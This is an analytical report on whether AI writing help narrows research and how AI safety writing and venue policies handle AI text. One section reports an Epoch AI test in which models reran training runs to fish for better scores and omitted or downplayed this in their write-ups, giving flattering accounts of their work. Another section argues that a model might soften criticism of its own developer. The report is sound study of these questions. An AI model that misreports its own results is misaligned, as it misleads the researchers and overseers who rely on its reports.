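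### Topics since ChatGPT

Studies of papers published since ChatGPT's release give little sign that research is becoming less diverse overall. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the diversity of topics stayed broadly stable. In a thesis on more than 60,000 abstracts from 2020 to 2024, Simona Raccuglia found that style changed but the abstracts did not become significantly more similar in vocabulary or overall meaning.

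Safari and Babaei found that the novelty of one group of authors' articles changed relative to another's. They studied 13,847 articles from 44 leading journals in information systems, a field concerned with how organizations use computing. They measured each article's novelty by how much its title and abstract differed in meaning from the ten most similar articles of the previous two years.

Before 2023, articles whose first author worked outside the main English-speaking countries were about 0.20 standard deviations more novel than other articles. Afterwards, the gap shrank by 0.18 and almost disappeared. This is roughly what one would expect if AI writing help had pulled these authors toward familiar ways of framing their work.

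But the study cannot show that novelty fell. Safari and Babaei rescaled the scores to average zero in every year, because a growing collection of earlier articles would otherwise make new ones look less novel. The gap would also have closed if articles from English-speaking countries had become more novel and the rest had not changed.

Safari and Babaei also don't know who used a language model. They say they measured a shift after 2022, not an effect of AI. Many articles published in 2023 must have been written before ChatGPT existed, so an effect of AI writing should look larger if the comparison starts in 2024, but the estimate was smaller, at 0.14. Generative AI also became a subject of research in information systems, and if authors in some countries studied it more than authors in others, their articles would have clustered together for that reason alone.

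In a short post, *AI makes you more creative. Until you stop*, Ghauri (2026) describes an analysis of 419,000 academic papers from before and after ChatGPT's launch. Writers using AI reportedly published more, and in higher-ranked journals, but became less creative than before once they no longer had it. Ghauri does not name the study or explain how it measured creativity, identified AI users or determined that they had stopped. Publication dates alone could not establish any of this, so the claim, though much repeated, is hard to assess and adds little to the case that research is becoming less diverse.

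### Asking a model for ideas

Experiments give stronger evidence that AI can make people's ideas more alike, though none of them involved scientific research. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), 61 students spent a week doing creative tasks such as listing uses for a brick. About half could use ChatGPT on the middle five days.

The students with ChatGPT had better ideas while they used it. On the last day, when nobody had it, they did about as well as the others on most measures, so the experiment does not support Ghauri's claim that creativity falls below its starting point. But their ideas stayed more alike than the other group's. When the researchers asked for uses of a sponge a month later, the average similarity was 0.39 among former ChatGPT users, up from 0.35 at the start, and 0.33 in the other group, down from 0.36.

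Johnson, Duckworth and Green found a similar pattern in personal statements by 372,793 applicants to American colleges. After ChatGPT's release, the applicants' wording became more varied but their ideas became more alike. AI use had the same two effects in controlled experiments. Research ideas could therefore be converging even though some studies find richer vocabulary in recent scientific papers. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a recent preprint also found that people who use AI for creative tasks produce less varied ideas as a group.

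A researcher who asks a model what to study next may be in much the same position as these students, unlike one who asks it to tidy up a finished paper, where the question, method and data are already fixed. Even a model that suggests topics has less influence in science than in a three-minute exercise, because a researcher also has to consider the available equipment, the grant and what colleagues already know. A theorist who needs only a laptop might be easier to sway than a chemist with an expensive instrument.

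### When everyone studies AI

Research could narrow even if scientists didn't use chatbots, if AI became a fashionable topic. Traberg and colleagues argue that the rush to study AI is narrowing both topics and methods.

Fashion alone can have a large effect. Suppose a field divides its papers equally among ten topics, one of which is AI. Two papers chosen at random then have a 10% chance of being on the same topic. If AI grows to 28% of papers and each of the other topics shrinks to 8%, the chance becomes

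0.28² + 9 × 0.08² = 0.136

or 13.6%. The field has become noticeably more concentrated, and a before-and-after study might well blame ChatGPT, though no author in the example used it.

Such a study could check for this by leaving out the papers about AI. In the example, the chance that two random papers from the other nine topics share a topic is 11% both before and after, so the apparent effect disappears. If the remaining papers had also become less diverse, a fashion for studying AI could not fully explain the change, although some other fashion might.

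Methods can narrow too, as they did when online questionnaires displaced measurements of behavior. A psychologist can now collect thousands of answers from a chatbot in an afternoon, which is a reason to choose such a study whether or not a model helps write it up. When a technology spreads to a billion people within a few years, many researchers should probably study it, but whether that shift is worthwhile also depends on what other work they give up.

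### Separating the causes

None of this evidence shows that help with writing has narrowed research. The clearest findings concern scientists who use AI as a method, and the most plausible cause of that narrowing is the supply of data. Studies of papers since 2022 mostly find no general narrowing. Safari and Babaei did find a shift but could not connect it to AI use. The experiments show ideas converging, but only when people asked a model for content.

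One result suggests that AI may not be narrowing research. Kusumegi and colleagues identified AI users by their prose, which makes their study more relevant to writing than Hao and colleagues' is, and found that these authors went on to cite newer and slightly less famous work. Citing a wider range of earlier research doesn't suggest that authors are converging on the same few questions, though they could be citing more varied papers in support of similar projects.

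Writing help could still narrow research indirectly. It saves the most time on papers with a standard form, so researchers might choose projects that lead to such papers, as the Programmable Mutter post on genres suggests. Comparing a paper before and after editing would not reveal this effect, because the author would have chosen the project months earlier.

A randomized experiment could detect whether AI assistance makes research less diverse. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) showed that experiments of the necessary size are possible when they sent AI-written feedback on more than 31,000 preprints in 150 fields as part of a randomized trial. Researchers could similarly offer some scientists a tool that only edits, offer others one that also suggests projects, and offer a third group nothing. After several years, specialists who did not know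 which group each scientist was in would classify everyone's research questions and methods.

If scientists given the editing tool chose as wide a range of projects as those not given it, writing help would be an unlikely cause of any narrowing of research. The comparison group would be the hardest part of the experiment to arrange, because its members could still use a chatbot.

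## AI safety research as a case

AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. They write machine learning papers, conceptual arguments, forum posts and company reports, and readers expect a different kind of support for claims in each. If AI writing assistance gave all four the same style, the differences between these standards could fade, even if the field as a whole stayed distinct from neighboring fields.

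### One risk in four kinds of writing

AI safety researchers take seriously the risk that AI systems will automate AI research, with each system speeding up work on the next, perhaps faster than people can check the results.

In a machine learning paper, a claim about this risk needs an experiment. The call for papers for ICML, one of the field's main conferences, requires authors to support every claim with reproducible experiments, sound theory or both. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on the questions of two unpublished papers. They describe the results as "early evidence" that agents can do the engineering but struggle with other parts of research. Their table of limitations begins with the small sample of five runs in total.

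Many such papers report scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, and the scores depend on details of the set-up. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* because papers gave different scores for the same model on the same benchmark and readers could not tell why. A sentence stating how many attempts the model had may therefore matter more than any hedge.

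A conceptual argument depends on its assumptions. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, sets out the assumptions behind experts' disagreement about how far automation could go, and what new evidence would help. An invented example shows why the assumptions matter. If each doubling of an AI's research ability makes research twice as fast, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, then each doubling takes 1.5/2 = 0.75 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next two take 9 and 6.75, and the total never exceeds 12/(1 − 0.75) = 48 months. Endless doublings in 48 months are impossible, so these assumptions cannot all hold indefinitely. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much work as the last, the intervals grow by a quarter each time and progress slows down. Most of the argument's caution is expressed by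 the word "if", which marks these figures as assumptions.

Forum posts rely more on the author's own judgment. Many posts on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's informal discussion takes place, open with an "epistemic status", a line such as "confident about the mechanism, guessing about the dates". The blog post *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) is similar in manner. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company crosses when it observes or expects AI to double the pace of progress. "From my reading", Cotra writes, "it looks like" Anthropic has already crossed it. The post also discloses that Cotra works at METR, the evaluation group whose report it discusses, but took no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report.

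Companies publish *system cards* or *model cards* with new models to report their test results. According to FutureSearch, Google's card for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating machine learning research as "not reached". That verdict comes without a probability, so a reader has to trust the company's tests. FutureSearch estimated a roughly 30% chance that Google would report crossing a threshold by late 2027. Cards can also qualify their figures in detail. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI shows how scores change with the amount of reasoning the model does, and warns that its figures for older models may differ slightly from those in earlier cards.

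Differences in wording can hide agreement about the evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate as a doubling of the pace of progress, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, while Cotra thought Anthropic already had. If METR and Anthropic measure from comparable starting points, the threshold lies inside the interval, so both statements are defensible. But an editor who changed both to "the threshold may have been reached" would hide the fact that one is a company's warning to investors and the other is a person's reading of a report.

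### What a shared style could remove or improve

AI writing assistance could erode the practice of stating probabilities. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 million and would prevent a harm of $20 million. It is worth taking if the chance of the harm is above 5%. A reader told that the chance is 2% should reject the measure, and one told 30% should accept it, but a reader told only that the harm "may" occur cannot decide. A model asked to polish a post would probably leave an explicit "30%" alone. The risk seems greater when a model drafts the post from notes that contain no figure, because the author may never think to estimate one.

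First-person statements of uncertainty are easier to lose. GPT-4 hardly ever referred to itself in the essays that Jiang and Hyland studied, and a model that writes this way might turn Cotra's "I did not … see the unredacted report" into a general remark about limited information, leaving the reader unsure whose information was limited.

Long conceptual arguments could lose their conditions when models summarize them. Models that summarized medical trials often left out doses and durations, and they could just as easily cut the "if" from an argument about doubling times, turning a conditional claim into a forecast. AI reviewers might also undervalue conceptual arguments, which have no experiment to reproduce. At one conference, AI reviewers commented on reproducibility far more often than human reviewers did.

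Some of these conventions deserve less protection than others, and losing disclaimers that are written only out of habit would do no harm. A probability can be as uninformative as "may" if nobody compares it with what happened, and an epistemic status can become an excuse for posting a careless argument.

AI help could also let more people take part. In the comments on a policy LessWrong adopted in 2025, one user argued that AI help could get good ideas "out of the drafts folder" when their authors write slowly or lack confidence. This user had asked a model how a certain kind of alignment researcher would react to a draft. The draft improved a lot but remained unpublished, perhaps rightly. Another user, who relied on Claude to turn thoughts into ordinary prose, compared two comments from the same discussion. The one written with Claude had 13 upvotes, and the other had 1. Two comments are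 weak evidence, but readers may well have overlooked a sound idea because of its wording.

People from other disciplines could benefit in the same way. An economist or biologist who knows something useful about AI risks may not know the field's vocabulary, and a model can explain it or translate a draft into it. The translation does harm if it removes the writer's own standard of evidence along with their terms. Nobody yet knows which approaches to AI safety will work, so the field has more reason than most to keep outsiders' ways of arguing.

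### The forums' rules

LessWrong's 2025 policy barred unedited and lightly edited AI text outside labeled sections. Established users could write with AI if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. First-time writers, who might need the most help with the forum's style, could not use AI text at all.

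LessWrong's staff revised the policy in 2026. In the announcement, they admitted that the rule about style had amounted to a ban, which moderators enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else. Authors must now put AI output in labeled blocks, including human text that a model has substantially edited and AI text that a person has edited. They don't need to label light editing, or facts and arguments that they found with a model's help but wrote up themselves. Software rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector, including those by established users.

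The main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony. They want to know what its author believes and to be able to ask why. The staff imagine an author who, when challenged on a confident claim, admits that they didn't write the sentence and aren't that confident. They also say that AI editing often adds qualifiers and changes words in ways that alter the meaning without the author noticing. Liao and colleagues found the same in computer science paragraphs.

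One moderator was more worried about AI text than the people who wrote the policy were, and wanted the blocks to look like quotations. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that the policy was too strict. Nanda often dictates a draft, has Google's Gemini tidy it up using earlier posts as a guide, and then edits the result. As written, the policy seemed to require labels on several of Nanda's widely read posts. The moderators replied that those posts were fine, partly because all four that Nanda had linked scored zero on the detector.

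That reply shows a weakness in the policy. Its purpose is to ensure that authors mean what they publish, but the detector responds to style. If a model changed "I think" to "the evidence shows" in one sentence of an otherwise human-written post, the detector would probably miss it.

The Alignment Forum, a smaller site for technical research, shares its database with LessWrong. According to its introduction, every post there automatically appears on LessWrong too, so the policy presumably also affects its authors. The EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism community, chose what its staff call a "liberal" option. They require authors to disclose AI use and make poor posts less visible, but otherwise let readers decide. The staff had seen many posts that looked good but contained hardly any ideas.

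### The conferences' rules

Much of the field's technical work appears at general machine learning conferences, which set their own rules on AI use. In its main track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) lets authors use any tool for writing and does not require them to document help with editing. For position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results, NeurIPS (2026) limited AI to copy-editing and similar changes. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, for the 2027 conference, has the most detailed list of rules. The year before, ICLR rejected papers that used models extensively without disclosing it.

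| Venue | AI drafts text | AI edits lightly | AI helps with ideas or analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2026 | Label required | Allowed | Allowed |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | Forbidden | Allowed if disclosed | Allowed if disclosed |
| NeurIPS main track, 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | Disclosure required if important to the method |
| ICML, 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, disclosure encouraged |
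| ICLR, 2027 | Disclosure recommended | Disclosure recommended | Disclosure required for hypotheses, methods and interpretation |

LessWrong and ICLR have almost opposite priorities for disclosing AI use. LessWrong requires authors to label sentences a model wrote but not arguments they took from it, while ICLR requires them to disclose that a model proposed the hypothesis and only recommends disclosing that it drafted the paper. Each rule suits its venue's standard of evidence. Readers of a forum post rely on the author's judgment, which the author's own words convey, whereas readers of an experimental paper need to know how the authors got the result. A researcher who posts the same work in both places has to satisfy both rules, which may help keep the two kinds of writing distinct.

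The NeurIPS position paper track gives some idea of how much conceptual writing models now do. NeurIPS ran an AI detector on passages of about 300 words. It flagged every passage in 28.2% of the position papers, up from 8.2% in 2025, but in only 2.1% of a sample of 2026 papers on datasets and evaluations. AI text was more common in the papers that rely more on prose to make their argument. Position papers also need no experiment, so they are easy to mass-produce, and the organizers saw some authors submit several papers as sole author.

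These figures depend on the length of the passages. When the passages were shortened to about 100 words, the share of position papers with at least 90% of passages flagged fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The organizers used the shorter passages and other evidence to reject 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, and asked for proof of human authorship for another 123. They argued that AI text is often slick but can depart from what its authors meant, and that reviewers then have to check it. In a small test, the detector never flagged human text that a model had only copy-edited. The rule therefore does not protect against the small changes to claims that polishing can introduce.

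The conferences also regulate reviewers. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers because authors serving as reviewers had broken AI-use rules they had agreed to. Some reviewers had to work without AI, while others could use it to understand papers and polish their reviews.

### Research reports written by AI agents

When an agent does the research as well as the writing, nobody may have checked how well the claims fit the evidence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each of computing on specialized chips to invent a new training method. The researchers compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain once they adjusted for slower training,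 and Fable 5's technique gave no improvement.

The models' write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which lets chance produce a good score. If the scores of such runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted its own reruns. Both write-ups also described the methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work those methods were based on.

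The models' omissions made the write-ups misleading, although Owen and Bye note that nothing in them was directly untrue. Machine learning has standards against both omissions. Researchers are supposed to report how they selected their results, and ICML requires them to distinguish their contribution from earlier work. A human author who used such a write-up without checking the logs would unknowingly break these standards.

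Kirgis and colleagues found a different failure. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use for each of two research questions. One, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect that new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Researchers who had written the original papers on these questions graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

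One reviewer called the paper on personas "dense and heavily hedged" and found it hard to tell what the agent had done. An AI reviewer the agent consulted had similarly complained about a "40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers". When AI reviewers raised fundamental problems, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of designing a better study. Liao and colleagues saw much the same thing when OpenAI's models revised paragraphs in response to their own criticisms. Yet caveats did not prevent overclaiming. The other paper concluded that no signal inside a model would work after testing only a few that failed.

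The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsh. But the AI reviewers raised many of the same problems, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. The study covered only two questions, so it cannot show how often agents write like this, and newer models may do better. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to reward authors who are open about limitations. The agents' papers suggest that reviewers will also have to judge whether a stated limitation is a real disclosure or a substitute for a missing experiment.

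### Writing about a company with its own model

AI safety researchers often write with help from models made by the same companies whose models they assess. A researcher might use Claude to polish a report on whether Claude deceives its users. This could bias the report in at least two ways. The model might soften criticism of its developer, whether or not anyone intended it to. It might also share a blind spot with the model under study and describe a deceptive answer as a harmless misunderstanding. The researcher might then accept the milder wording.

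This is an argument, and none of the studies described here measures such an effect. The Epoch AI test comes closest because it found that models gave flattering accounts of their own work, but an agent that inflates its score to complete a task is not necessarily biased toward the company that built it. A developer might even train its models to be especially frank about their own faults.

An experiment could settle whether models soften criticism of their own developers more than criticism of other companies. Researchers could take critical reports on several companies, make copies with the company names swapped, and have each company's model polish all of them. People who did not know which model had edited each report would then count the criticisms the model had softened. If models softened both equally, the worry about favoritism would be unfounded. The shared blind spots could still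 remain, and using another company's model would help only if its blind spots were different.

### What has not been measured

None of the studies described here measures whether the field's kinds of writing are becoming more alike, or maps its topics and the groups of authors who cite one another. Hedging has fallen in machine learning abstracts, but that result combines all topics and doesn't cover forum posts.

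LessWrong would be a good place to test this, because its archive goes back long before ChatGPT. Researchers could count stated probabilities, first-person doubts and epistemic statuses in each year's posts on AI safety, then do the same for conference papers by the same authors. It would be evidence of convergence if the posts became more like the papers after 2022, and faster than before. Citations between posts and papers would show whether the two groups of readers were merging for other reasons. If AI editing had been removing the probabilities, doubts and epistemic statuses, they should also have become more common again after the forum tightened enforcement in 2026 and began rejecting AI-written posts by established users.
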